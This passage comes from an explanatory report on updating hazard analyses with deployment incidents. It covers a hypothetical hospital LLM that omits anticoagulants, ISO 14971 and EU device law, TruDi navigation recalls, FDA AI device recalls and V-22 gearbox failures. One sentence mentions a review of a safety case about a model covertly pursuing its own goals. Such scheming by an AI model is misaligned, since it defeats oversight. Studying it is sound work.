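# Feeding deployment incidents and monitoring data back into hazard analyses

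## From a field event to a changed hazard analysis

A hazard analysis examines how a system could harm people and the measures meant to prevent that harm. Engineers write it before the system enters use, so much of it rests on estimates, such as how often a part will fail, how reliably a tired person will carry out a check, and which situations will arise. Engineers then correct those estimates using field events. A field event is anything observed in use that may bear on safety, such as an accident, a complaint or an anomaly in monitoring data. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had procedures for using such events to update the analysis.

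The practice is newer in AI. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that an existing risk assessment standard already stresses comparing predicted with actual outcomes. But they list how to link usage data and incident reports to the risk analysis as an open problem for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks.

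### One hospital and its hazard log

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, to draft discharge summaries. Family doctors read these letters to learn what happened in hospital and which treatment should continue. The model drafts each letter from the patient's notes, and a clinician checks and signs it.

Before launch, the hospital's safety team considered the case of a draft that omits an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. The omission is a hazard, meaning a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. Harm is the injury itself, here a stroke. A hazard leads to harm through a hazardous situation, in which a person is exposed to the hazard, as when the family doctor relies on the signed letter and does not renew the prescription. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical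 device risk management, includes incorrect information among its examples of hazards. The consultancy Johner Institute, in *hazard and hazardous situation*, notes that this often confuses people, because a wrong display injures nobody directly. The display can cause injury only through a chain of further events, and each event is a place to intervene.

A risk control is a measure that intervenes, and the hospital's main one is the clinician's check before signing. A safety requirement is a testable statement of what the system must do to keep a risk acceptable, such as "no letter may leave without a signature." If a pharmacist spots the missing drug before the patient is harmed, the event is a near miss.

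Exposure is the amount of use over which events are counted, in this case the number of drafts. A count without it can mislead badly. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) reanalysed reports of exits from autonomous mode by self-driving cars on test in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most exits, 224, and Zoox had 58, but Zoox's rate per thousand miles was about seven times Waymo's.

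A hazard log is a maintained record of each hazard's causes, estimated risk, controls and status. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires the log to cover the whole life of every hazard, from detection to monitoring, with timestamps or version control. England has one clinical safety standard for makers of health software (DCB0129) and another for the organisations that use it (DCB0160). In many places, however, there is no log to correct. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that 70% of the digital products listed by 204 NHS organisations in a study had no documented safety assurance. In its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, NHS England concedes that the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. The review's focus groups also wanted stronger monitoring after launch.

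The invented hospital does have a log. Its team assumed that the model would drop an anticoagulant from 1 draft in 1,000 and that clinicians would miss 1 such omission in 100. Multiplying these rates gives 1 defective signed letter per 100,000 drafts.

### Detection, evidence and triage

The loop starts when a nurse taking a routine blood sample learns that a patient has stopped his anticoagulant because the letter did not mention it. He is well. A search of the complaints file finds three more such letters, making four in the first 50,000 drafts.

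Detection of this kind depends on luck, since a reader cannot easily notice what a letter lacks. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) had clinicians at a Dutch hospital rate 292 unedited machine-written summaries alongside the physicians' own. Twenty scored low for completeness, and five of those lacked medication details. The raters found no invented content, but they worked without the patients' full records, so they could have missed both omissions and plausible inventions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study of machine-written clinical notes in which Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences and reported a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The two studies differ in task, model and method, so the gap between their results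 proves little, but it does give a hospital reason to look for errors itself. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, written for tools that turn consultations into notes, calls for continuing audits of the documentation and for monitoring data that the hospital gathers independently of the manufacturer.

Next the team saves the notes the model received, the draft, the clinician's edits, the signed letter, and the versions of the model and prompt (the standing instructions given to the model). This is urgent because an update next week may make the event impossible to reproduce. The team may not be able to get all of this evidence. At the Dutch hospital, the software vendor selected the model and kept the exact wording of the prompt secret.

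Triage compares the event with the log and has four possible outcomes. If the clinician had restored the drug before signing, the event would be *expected*, because the log already listed the omission and the control would have worked. The team would add it to the count and do nothing further. Four defective letters, when the log's estimate was half of one, suggest an event *more frequent or severe than estimated*. They could equally indicate a *failed control*, if clinicians have begun to sign without reading. NHS England's guidance names over-reliance by users as a risk of this sort of product.

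The team can use stored drafts to tell whether the model is omitting more than assumed or the clinicians' check is catching less. In a random sample of 10,000 drafts, the team finds 11 that omit an anticoagulant, close to the 10 expected from the log. The model is therefore doing about as well as assumed, and the clinicians' check is letting through far more than 1 omission in 100. The team records the event as a failed control and will have to raise its estimate of the overall rate.

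The remaining outcome is a *new hazard*, for which the log has no entry. Suppose a draft recommended a change of dose that no clinician had ordered. A busy team could file this under "incorrect information", but almost any event would fit that heading, and the log would never grow. The event needs its own entry and a fresh analysis if the causes and controls in the existing entry would not have led anyone to expect this sequence of events. Large AI developers do not always provide for that step. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework scored 10% on it. The company had committed to reviewing its risk domains at least once a year, but had not described how a risk discovered after release would trigger new risk modelling.

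Triage is also easier when analysts have written down in advance what would prove them wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the company's argument that one of its models could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals, and says the argument should state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

### Finding the cause

"The clinician missed it" describes the event but explains little. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, distinguishes deficiencies in the physical model, in the protective equipment, and in the organisation or its procedures, all of which operating experience can expose. The same distinction applies on a ward, where each kind of deficiency needs a different repair. The analysis may have been wrong about how drugs enter the notes.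 The signing screen may display the draft without the medication chart, so that clinicians have to open a second window to check it. Or the ward may discharge most patients in the last hour of a shift.

In the example, the team finds two causes. All four patients had paused the drug for surgery and restarted it afterwards. The notes recorded the pause, but the restart appeared only on the chart, which the model does not receive. The signing screen did not show the chart either, so the clinician and the model were missing the same information. The team had therefore been wrong to treat the model's and clinician's errors as independent when it multiplied 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 100.

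### Re-estimating the rate

At 1 event per 100,000 drafts, the hospital should expect 0.5 events in 50,000. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing four or more is

$$P(N \ge 4) = 1 - e^{-0.5}\left(1 + 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{2} + \frac{0.5^3}{6}\right) \approx 0.0018,$$

or about 0.2%. Bad luck is a poor explanation, though not an impossible one. A hospital that ran the same test every quarter on 300 such entries would get a result this rare roughly every other quarter by chance alone. Events also cluster. In the California data, the monthly counts of two of the four companies varied two to three times as much as a Poisson model allows, and once Pan and colleagues corrected for this, Waymo's apparent improvement over time was no longer distinguishable from zero. Four defective letters from one ward in one week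 would be closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

The test discredits the old figure without supplying a new one. Dividing 4 by 50,000 gives 1 in 12,500, but this discards whatever knowledge stood behind the original estimate. A Bayesian update keeps it. The team expresses its earlier belief as a gamma distribution, a curve over the possible rates whose two parameters behave like a number of events and an amount of exposure. It decides that the old estimate is worth 1 event in 100,000 drafts. For Poisson counts, updating is then plain addition:

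$$\text{Gamma}(1,\ 100{,}000) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{Gamma}(1+4,\ 100{,}000+50{,}000).$$

The new mean is 5 in 150,000, or 1 in 30,000, a bit more than three times the old rate. There is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 1.1 and 6.8 per 100,000. The result depends heavily on how much weight the team gave its original estimate. If the team had treated the same estimate as worth 10 events in a million drafts, the new mean would have been 1 in 75,000. An estimate that began as a guess should therefore be given little weight.

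This calculation assumes that the hospital hears of every event. Suppose it hears of only one in ten. If the old estimate also came from such reports, both the old and new counts are too low by a factor of ten, and the true rate is nearer 1 in 3,000. If the old estimate came from tests in which someone checked every draft, only the new count is too low. Four reports from 50,000 drafts are then equivalent to four events in 5,000 fully observed drafts, and the updated mean is 5 in 105,000, or 1 in 21,000. The team should not accept that figure, because at the old rate the chance of receiving four or more reports would be about one in four million. So strong a contradiction is a reason to drop the prior and use the reports alone, which imply 40 events in 50,000 drafts, or 1 in 1,250. That rate would mean that clinicians miss four omissions in five.

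Under-reporting affects every field that relies on people to come forward, and the fraction of events missed seldom stays constant. A news story can double the number of reports while the number of events stays the same. Ziosi and colleagues warn that voluntary AI incident databases may hold the events that drew the most public attention rather than the most likely or most serious ones. Pan and colleagues use incident narratives to classify causes but decline to compute rates from them. The hospital can avoid this problem by comparing all 50,000 signed letters with the charts and counting the events itself.

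### From requirement to verified fix

Changing the conditions under which clinicians work is a better corrective action than sending a memo asking them to take more care. The team therefore writes a new safety requirement: before anyone can sign, the screen must list each anticoagulant on the current chart that the draft omits, and the clinician must restore it or record why not. Software can enforce this and testers can check it, whichever model wrote the draft. The requirement also creates a hazard, because people learn to click through warnings that are usually wrong, so the team adds that hazard to the log.

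The team tests the fix directly because waiting for complaints to stop would be slow. When no event occurs in *n* uses, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. After 50,000 clean drafts, the true rate could still be 6 per 100,000, which is higher than the updated estimate that prompted the repair. Showing that the rate had fallen below 1 per 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean drafts. The team runs the four preserved cases through the new screen, along with several hundred constructed cases in which a drug stops and restarts. It then monitors the live rate as a slower check.

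Last, it looks for the same weakness elsewhere. Insulin and epilepsy drugs are also stopped and restarted around surgery. The outpatient clinic drafts its letters with the same assistant, and other hospitals have bought the product. Defence engineers use the name FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system) for a closed process like this, which follows each failure to a verified fix.

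The revised log entry takes its risk rating from the grid in the *UK Core Hazard Log*, which combines likelihood and consequence into a score from 1 to 5, where 5 is unacceptable. As a precaution, the hospital scores every defective letter as if harm had followed.

| | Before the event | After the event |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Draft omits an anticoagulant | Unchanged |
| Cause | Model overlooks the drug in the notes | Also: restart after surgery appears only on the chart |
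| Control | Clinician checks the draft | Clinician checks the draft against a list of omitted drugs |
| Estimated rate | 1 in 100,000 drafts | 1 in 30,000 before the fix; full count under way |
| Likelihood and consequence | Very low, major | Low, major |
| Risk rating | 2 | 3 until live data confirm the fix |
| Status | Accepted | Open; similar drugs and clinic letters under review |

### Why machine learning strains the loop

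Ziosi and colleagues observe that the classical methods of hazard analysis were developed around bounded, deterministic systems. A pump has a specified flow rate and fails when it falls short. Nobody has written a complete specification of a good discharge summary, and the Dutch tool's prompt guided the model to leave out routine or non-critical details, so an omission becomes an error only when a clinician judges that the detail mattered. Inspecting the components may not show what went wrong either. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, its model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it, yet no single component has evidently failed. Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so the same notes can yield a sound draft on one run and a defective one on the next. If certain notes trigger an omission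 in 5% of runs, a single rerun will look clean 19 times out of 20. It takes 59 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate on those notes is below 5%.

The system also changes while the team is studying it. Pan and colleagues stress that evidence from one configuration may not hold after a change of model, prompt or tool. The hospital's 50,000 drafts may therefore be three short records of three different systems, none long enough to support a rate. The same model can also be used in otherwise unrelated products. A weakness that causes a missing drug in a hospital might cause a missing contract clause in a law firm, and neither organisation has any reason to read the other's log. A second copy of the model is not a dependable checker of the first, either. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so their separate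 failure rates can't simply be multiplied to get the chance that both fail.

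## Medical devices and the ISO 14971 risk file

The team in the example compared four defective letters with its hazard log because it was conscientious. Clause 10 of ISO 14971 requires medical device makers to look for such events and to reopen the analysis when they find one. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators in Europe and the United States recognise it. A device maker's hazard log is part of a risk management file, which also contains the plans, analyses and test results that support each entry.

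### What Clause 10 asks of a maker

BSI's *Production, post-production and the new ISO 14971* describes the clause as four steps. The manufacturer first sets up a system for gathering and reviewing information and documents it in the risk management plan, along with its methods, which may include statistical tests for trends. Doing this before launch matters because a manufacturer that has not recorded the software version with each complaint cannot later sort its complaints by version.

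The 2019 edition then requires the maker to collect information actively instead of waiting for complaints. Sources include users, suppliers, public information on similar devices, and information on products outside medicine that work on the same principle.

The maker then reviews whether any of this affects safety. It must check whether the file is missing a hazard or hazardous situation, whether an estimated risk is no longer acceptable, whether the benefits still outweigh the risk that remains after all the controls, and whether the generally acknowledged state of the art has changed. The hospital's triage covered only new hazards and changed risks, but a device that has never failed can still offer too little benefit or fall behind the state of the art. For example, if a rival product does the same job with half the complications, a risk that doctors accepted last year may no longer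 be worth taking.

If the review finds any of these problems, the maker must review the file, assess new risks, reassess old ones and decide whether to add controls. It must also consider the devices it has already sold, since changing only future production leaves patients with existing devices at risk. Finally, it evaluates how the finding affects its earlier risk management work, and top management can use the result when it reviews whether the process is still suitable. A wrong probability may only need correcting, but if the team missed a hazard because nobody consulted surgeons, the company's other files probably have the same gap. ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), the companion guide usually cited as ISO/TR 24971, gives practical methods for these steps.

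Peter (2022), in *Use of Production and Post-Production Information in Risk Management*, gives three worked examples from the viewpoint of an investigator at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A maker of spinal implants finds a growing number of visibly contaminated devices. Its risk file already lists contamination and relies on a validated cleaning process to control it, so that control has failed. A maker of patient monitors traces inaccurate readings to moisture inside the casing, and has to add an entry to its file, change the design and probably recall monitors already in use. A maker of intravenous catheters learns from the FDA's public database that components broke apart and seriously injured a patient. Its file had rated the harm from that failure as negligible, so it has to raise the severity estimate.

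Manufacturers often don't update the risk file with incident and monitoring data. At a 2023 conference covered in RAPS's *MedCon*, Peter described inspections that found recurring complaints with no matching entry in the risk file, and companies with no procedure for updating it. Some companies based their threshold for corrective action only on how often a fault occurred, so a rare but lethal fault might never lead to corrective action.

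### Deadlines and trends in European law

Articles 83 to 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation make much of this a legal requirement. Article 83 requires every manufacturer to run post-market surveillance, the planned collection and review of experience with a product after its release, and to use the results to improve its risk management. Article 84 requires a written surveillance plan. Manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices summarise the results in a report under Article 85. All other manufacturers must produce a periodic safety update report under Article 86, at least yearly for the higher-risk classes (IIb and III) and at least every two years for class IIa. That report must include sales volume, an estimate of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often people use it, so regulators have some measure of exposure to compare with the number of incidents.

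Article 87 generally gives makers 15 days to report a serious incident, counted from the day they become aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. Makers must report once a causal link is reasonably possible, and those that are unsure must still report. European guidance treats a deterioration as unanticipated when the risk analysis did not include the condition that led to it, so a gap in the risk file can shorten the deadline.

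Under the trend reporting rules in Article 88, the maker must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of expected side effects, or of incidents too minor to report individually, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. Frequency is compared with the rate the maker itself declared foreseeable. Suppose it declared 1 mislabelled image in 1,000 and then finds 30 in 20,000. It expected 20, and a count of 30 or more would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. If it had declared 1 in 500, it would have expected 40, and the same 30 would not require a report. A maker that sets a high estimate before launch can therefore avoid reporting later, unless someone challenges the estimate. AI-enabled devices can also be subject to separate incident-reporting duties under the EU's AI Act.

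### TruDi before and after machine learning

TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery, which takes place close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries. It shows surgeons the tip of their instrument on a scan taken beforehand. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi, which had been on sale for about three years. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) counted the unconfirmed reports the FDA had received. These described seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. At least 10 people were reported injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

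Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, and both sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the injuries and the system or its AI.

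Reports rose from about 2.7 a year (eight in about three years) to about 24 a year (100 in a little over four years). Chance cannot account for this ninefold rise, but growth in use could. Because the early count is so small, the data are statistically compatible with an unchanged rate per operation if use grew anywhere from about four to twenty times. That much growth is plausible for a new product, particularly one whose early years included 2020, when hospitals postponed much elective surgery. Reporting habits may also have changed, since lawsuits and recalls prompt people to file reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one event.

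TruDi's competitors had similar problems. *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) found 1,565 reports on sinus navigation systems of all makes in the FDA's database for 2018 to 2022, or more than 300 a year. Imprecision made up 23.3% of the device-related problems. The odds of a fluid leak were 16.5 times as high with imprecision as with other device faults, but the data included only 14 leaks, so the true ratio could be from about 4 to 74. The reports do not include market share, so TruDi's 24 reports a year could be high or low for its share of the market.

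Even a proven rise per operation would not show that the machine learning was at fault. According to the FDA clearance summary for a 2023 version, which Innolitics reproduces, TruDi tracks the instrument with a pad that generates a magnetic field. The field induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the software calculates the tip's position and draws it on the scan. The machine learning, according to a company post, instead identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. A tip displayed in the wrong place therefore points first to the tracking, the instrument's calibration or the alignment of scan and patient. The algorithm could still contribute by mislabelling an artery or proposing a path too close to one. The release that introduced it could also have altered other code.

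The recall records support this caution. Miscalibrated suction instruments had already made TruDi display the tip's orientation wrongly in three lots that Acclarent recalled, according to Consumer Recalls USA's *Acclarent, Inc. recalls TruDi NAV Suction, TDNS070Z, 70 Degree Tip Angle*. In November 2021, a month after publicising the new AI features, the company recalled 1,543 suction instruments for faulty calibration. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021) lists damage to the carotid artery among the possible harms. Any reports that this recall prompted would be included in the "after" count regardless of how the algorithm performed.

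A later recall is harder for the maker to dismiss, because it shows that at least one software change caused position errors. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that version 2.3.1 of the software displayed the tip of one type of curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong position. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change", and Acclarent told hospitals to stop using the two together until they had installed version 2.3.2. But the record does not mention machine learning, and the two stroke patients had balloon procedures, so this fault does not readily explain their injuries.

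### Running TruDi through Clause 10

The maker can answer many questions that outsiders cannot, provided it planned to collect the necessary data. Before the maker added machine learning, its plan should have specified how to count operations, perhaps from each workstation's log, and what rate of position errors to expect. Each log would need to record the software version, the instrument, the alignment quality, the anatomy as the algorithm labelled it and the path it proposed. Logs from uneventful operations matter as much as logs from operations in which patients were injured, because the maker needs to compare the two. When Integra bought the product in 2024, it would have needed these records along with the complaints.

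FDA's *Navigational Accuracy Errors Associated with Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017) had warned surgeons about the hazard "tip displayed in the wrong place" before TruDi went on sale, so any competent risk file would already list it. At review, the maker has to find out whether the error happens more often per operation than it estimated, and whether surgeons still catch it by checking the display against landmarks they can see. "Algorithm mislabels an artery" has different causes and controls, so it needs its own entry.

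To measure the algorithm's effect, the maker should compare systems with and without the feature over the same months. Growth in use and changes in reporting would then affect both groups, whereas they could distort a before-and-after comparison. For each injury, the maker can also try counterfactual replay, which runs the recorded operation again with one factor changed. If the displayed tip stays in the same wrong place with the machine learning switched off, the algorithm did not cause the position error. It might still have encouraged the surgeon to take a dangerous route, so the maker would also have to examine the proposed path.

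One of the lawsuits alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Even if that is true, the figure means little without a breakdown of the other 20%. A boundary drawn a millimetre off may be harmless in most of the sinus but disastrous beside the carotid artery, so a risk file would have to separate those cases.

The maker also needs evidence of the feature's benefit. For the 2023 version it relied on bench and simulated-use tests, with average errors of 0.55 mm and 1.2 mm, and the FDA required no clinical data. Those tests suggest that the tracking works under controlled conditions, but they do not show that path planning makes surgery safer. The maker would have to learn from use whether it does, and weigh any benefit against any new risk the feature brings.

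If the review found an unacceptable risk, the maker could disable the feature on systems already in hospitals while it worked on a repair. It should also use the process review in Clause 10 to ask whether it tests enough combinations of parts, because two faults have appeared only in combinations. The 2023 fault arose when a particular curette was used with a particular software version. In October 2025 Integra recalled 1,198 adapters because certain revisions of the adapter and the patient tracker might together miss the accuracy specification, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025).

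### What recalls and report forms leave out

Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market by the 510(k) route, where makers show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without testing it on patients. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 AI-enabled devices and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, 109 of those for diagnostic or measurement errors. They counted each pairing of a device and a recall number, so there were fewer than 182 separate faults. The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures.

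About 43% of the AI device recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices. Reuters described this as twice the recall rate, but the figure measures how early recalls happened. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had been recalled, a lower rate than for devices without AI. One would expect early recalls if the first year of use is exposing faults that clinical testing would have caught. The odds of recall were 2.8 times higher for devices with no reported clinical validation, which is consistent with that explanation.

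Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may be a reason. But their analysis did not adjust for units sold, and a widely used device has more users who could find its faults.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for warnings that might have preceded recalls by matching 903 AI devices against the FDA's database and the safety notices of 18 European countries. Reported problems with how people used a device were associated with roughly three times the hazard of recall, though the interval, 0.97 to 10.7, just includes 1, which would mean no effect. More troubling, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report or notice in either source. Matching by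 name will have missed some, but a maker that watched only public reports would often have had no warning of a recall.

The FDA collects reports of device problems in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, covering a set of 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the events, which may reflect conscientious reporting or heavy use as much as poor quality.

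The forms were also badly incomplete. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. Only two reports were classed as deaths, and neither narrative connected the death to the device. In another case, the maker reported an injury after a heart analysis missed disease, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake. Reuters describes a similar dispute over 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic concluded that its device had missed one event and attributed some of the others to how the data were displayed, but declined to explain every case fully.

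Better-completed forms would still miss an important kind of algorithm failure. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. One in five patients with that score should be healthy, so there is nothing to report. But if the device gives 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong, though no single case reveals it. Babic and colleagues point out that MAUDE has no place for such a finding. It also has no place for changes in the kind of patients a device is used on, changes in how symptoms relate to disease, or very different outputs for nearly identical patients. Doctors who find a tool useless and ignore it will not file a report.

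### Looking for causes in clinical records

Hospital records, unlike event reports, include the patients for whom nothing went wrong. Yan Jia's doctoral work at the University of York uses machine learning on such records to check and update a safety analysis. In *A framework for assurance of medication safety using machine learning* (2021), Jia, Lawton and colleagues apply the idea to beta-blockers, which help control an irregular heartbeat after chest surgery such as removal of the oesophagus.

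Clinicians and safety engineers first check each step of care against a fixed list of deviations, such as a dose that is omitted, late or the wrong size, and write down what they think could cause each one. Process mining, which reconstructs the order of events from timestamps, then shows how care was actually delivered. A second method builds a Bayesian network from the data, a diagram of which factors depend statistically on which others. If the data contradict the experts' analysis, the team has a reason to reopen it. They may find a cause that nobody listed, or learn that one they feared rarely leads to the deviation.

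The data alone cannot settle the disagreement. Doctors may withhold a beta-blocker because a patient's blood pressure is already too low, and an algorithm could mistake that sound decision for an error that precedes a bad outcome. The network will also omit any cause that nobody recorded, such as an interrupted handover. The method is most useful for helping clinicians decide where to look. A device maker would also need access to hospital records to use it, which few makers have by default.

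### When the remedy is a new model

Field data often give a maker reason to retrain its model, but it must normally seek new FDA clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get the FDA's agreement in advance. The plan lists the intended changes, describes how the maker will gather data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and assesses the risks. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans at the end of 2024. TechTarget notes that the recommendations are non-binding.

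Suppose a maker finds that its model outlines the sinuses poorly in patients who have had earlier surgery. If its plan covers retraining on new kinds of scan, the maker can add such patients to the training data and test the new model on scans kept apart from training. It can then release the model without another submission only if the model meets the agreed criteria. The plan does not cover a change that gives the device a new intended use. It also does not cover most remedies for a hazard that nobody foresaw, since the maker could hardly have described them beforehand. Even for changes the plan covers, the maker must still update its risk file and report a correction made to reduce a risk to health.

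The entry for TruDi's 2023 version, *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)*, records no such plan. Biosense Webster, the applicant for that clearance, has such a plan for a heart navigation system that the FDA (2026) cleared in February 2026.

US rules on monitoring devices after release have become firmer on paper. Since February 2026 the FDA's quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device companies, which makes feedback from use a potential input to risk management. Peter observed that the old regulation mentioned risk once. The FDA has been slower to set specific expectations for algorithms. A draft guidance of January 2025 recommended that makers plan how to monitor the performance of AI devices in use, and in September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure that performance. By early 2026 the agency had not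 made continuous performance monitoring a general requirement.

The agency also has fewer people to examine what manufacturers send it. Reuters found that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's main unit for assessing such devices had left or lost their jobs since early 2025. Their work had included trying to break the models and checking whether performance deteriorated over time. The health department says it is still recruiting and applies the same standards as before, but two former employees said the workload of some device reviewers had nearly doubled.

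## The V-22 Osprey and failure reporting in defence programmes

A medical device maker keeps its hazards and controls in one risk management file, but US defence programmes usually divide the work between two systems. Reliability engineers use a FRACAS to track each failure until someone has fixed its cause. Safety engineers use a hazard tracking system, the defence version of a hazard log, to track each hazard until someone with the necessary authority has accepted the remaining risk. A failure therefore changes the hazard analysis only if someone transfers the finding from the FRACAS to the hazard tracking system.

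### Two systems and the link between them

The Pentagon's guide to FRACAS is a 1995 handbook, MIL-HDBK-2155. An operator or tester first reports the failure, recording the part, its hours in service and the conditions at the time. Engineers confirm that the failure was real and look for its cause, cutting the part open if necessary. A failure review board, whose members have the authority to commit staff and money, then decides on a corrective action. The board closes the report once the change is in place and evidence shows that it worked, or once it has recorded a reason for doing nothing. Replacing the broken part isn't enough to close the report, even if the aircraft can fly again.

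Hazard tracking follows MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard for system safety. Revision E dates from 2012, and the Pentagon amended it in September 2023. Task 106 requires the tracking system to record each hazard, the accidents it could cause and their severity and probability, the controls, the evidence that those controls work, and the signed acceptance of any remaining risk. A contractor has to perform the task only if the contract includes it.

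Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic) to 4, and probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). A 1D hazard could kill people or destroy the aircraft and has a "remote" probability, which in the case below means at least once in a million flight hours. The standard ranks 1D as a serious risk. Only a senior official above the programme manager can accept a serious risk, and a representative of the users must formally agree first.

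These duties continue after the system enters service. The programme office must keep updating the hazard record with accident and equipment-health data, and stay in touch with the people who use the system. If a known hazard proves riskier than the office had estimated, an official must decide again whether to accept the risk.

### One cracked gear in both systems

The V-22 Osprey is a tiltrotor, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and swings its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. The US Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy fly it, and the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) manages it for them through a joint programme office. A gearbox at each wingtip slows the engine's rotation by a factor of about 38 and drives the rotor. Bell, which is responsible for the gearboxes, makes most of the power gears from a steel called X-53. The steel sometimes contains inclusions, specks of foreign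 material from which a crack can grow. Many are too small for existing inspection methods to find.

The aviation news outlet The Air Current reported in August 2024 that the manufacturer and NAVAIR had known about inclusions in this steel since 2011. An inclusion first caused a gear to fail in flight in 2013. If both systems work, the crew learns of such a failure from a cockpit warning that a magnetic detector has caught metal chips in the gearbox oil. The crew lands, mechanics replace the gearbox, and a laboratory traces the crack to an inclusion. The review board then asks how to prevent the next failure. Bell had no good answer, because its audits of suppliers found no fault in their processes. The board should therefore keep the failure report open.

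The safety engineers should meanwhile revise the hazard entry. They now have a confirmed cause and can estimate how often it occurs by dividing the first event by the fleet's flight hours. Since nobody can remove the cause, safety depends on the crew landing before the gear breaks up. The engineers should therefore add a safety requirement, such as a maximum flying time after the first chip warning, and the people who write flight manuals and train crews must put it into practice.

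The link between failures and hazard analyses can break early if mechanics fit a new gearbox and nobody tells the safety engineers why the old one failed. On the V-22, the safety engineers did get that information, but the programme did not put the resulting assessments through formal acceptance or tell crews how much the assessments relied on them.

### Assessments that nobody accepted

Bell's engineers wrote formal risk assessments in 2014, 2020 and 2022, which The Air Current obtained. They estimated how often inclusions crack gears and adjusted for the weight of the critical gears, since a larger gear is more likely to contain an inclusion. They then multiplied the result by the chance that a cracked gear would destroy the aircraft before the pilot could land. They had little basis for estimating that chance, and in 2014 they settled on 50%. Depending on the assumptions, their estimates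 ranged from one catastrophic failure in 10 million flight hours to more than one in a million.

The results depended on where the aircraft was assumed to fly. In 2020 the engineers assumed that Navy Ospreys would spend 80% of their time over open water with nowhere to land, which raised the Navy's expected rate to about eight catastrophic failures per million hours. A later assessment cut that share to 40%.

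Before the 2023 crash, ten gears had failed in flight because of inclusions. All ten produced chip warnings, and all ten aircraft landed safely. This record was limited evidence against the 50% estimate, because at least some of the failures involved gears that share their load with several others, and a gearbox can keep running with one of those gears cracked. The estimate had looked too pessimistic because, if a failed gear had an even chance of destroying the aircraft, ten safe landings in a row would happen only about once in a thousand times. But even ten comparable failures that all ended in safe landings would have been compatible with a 26% chance of disaster each time.

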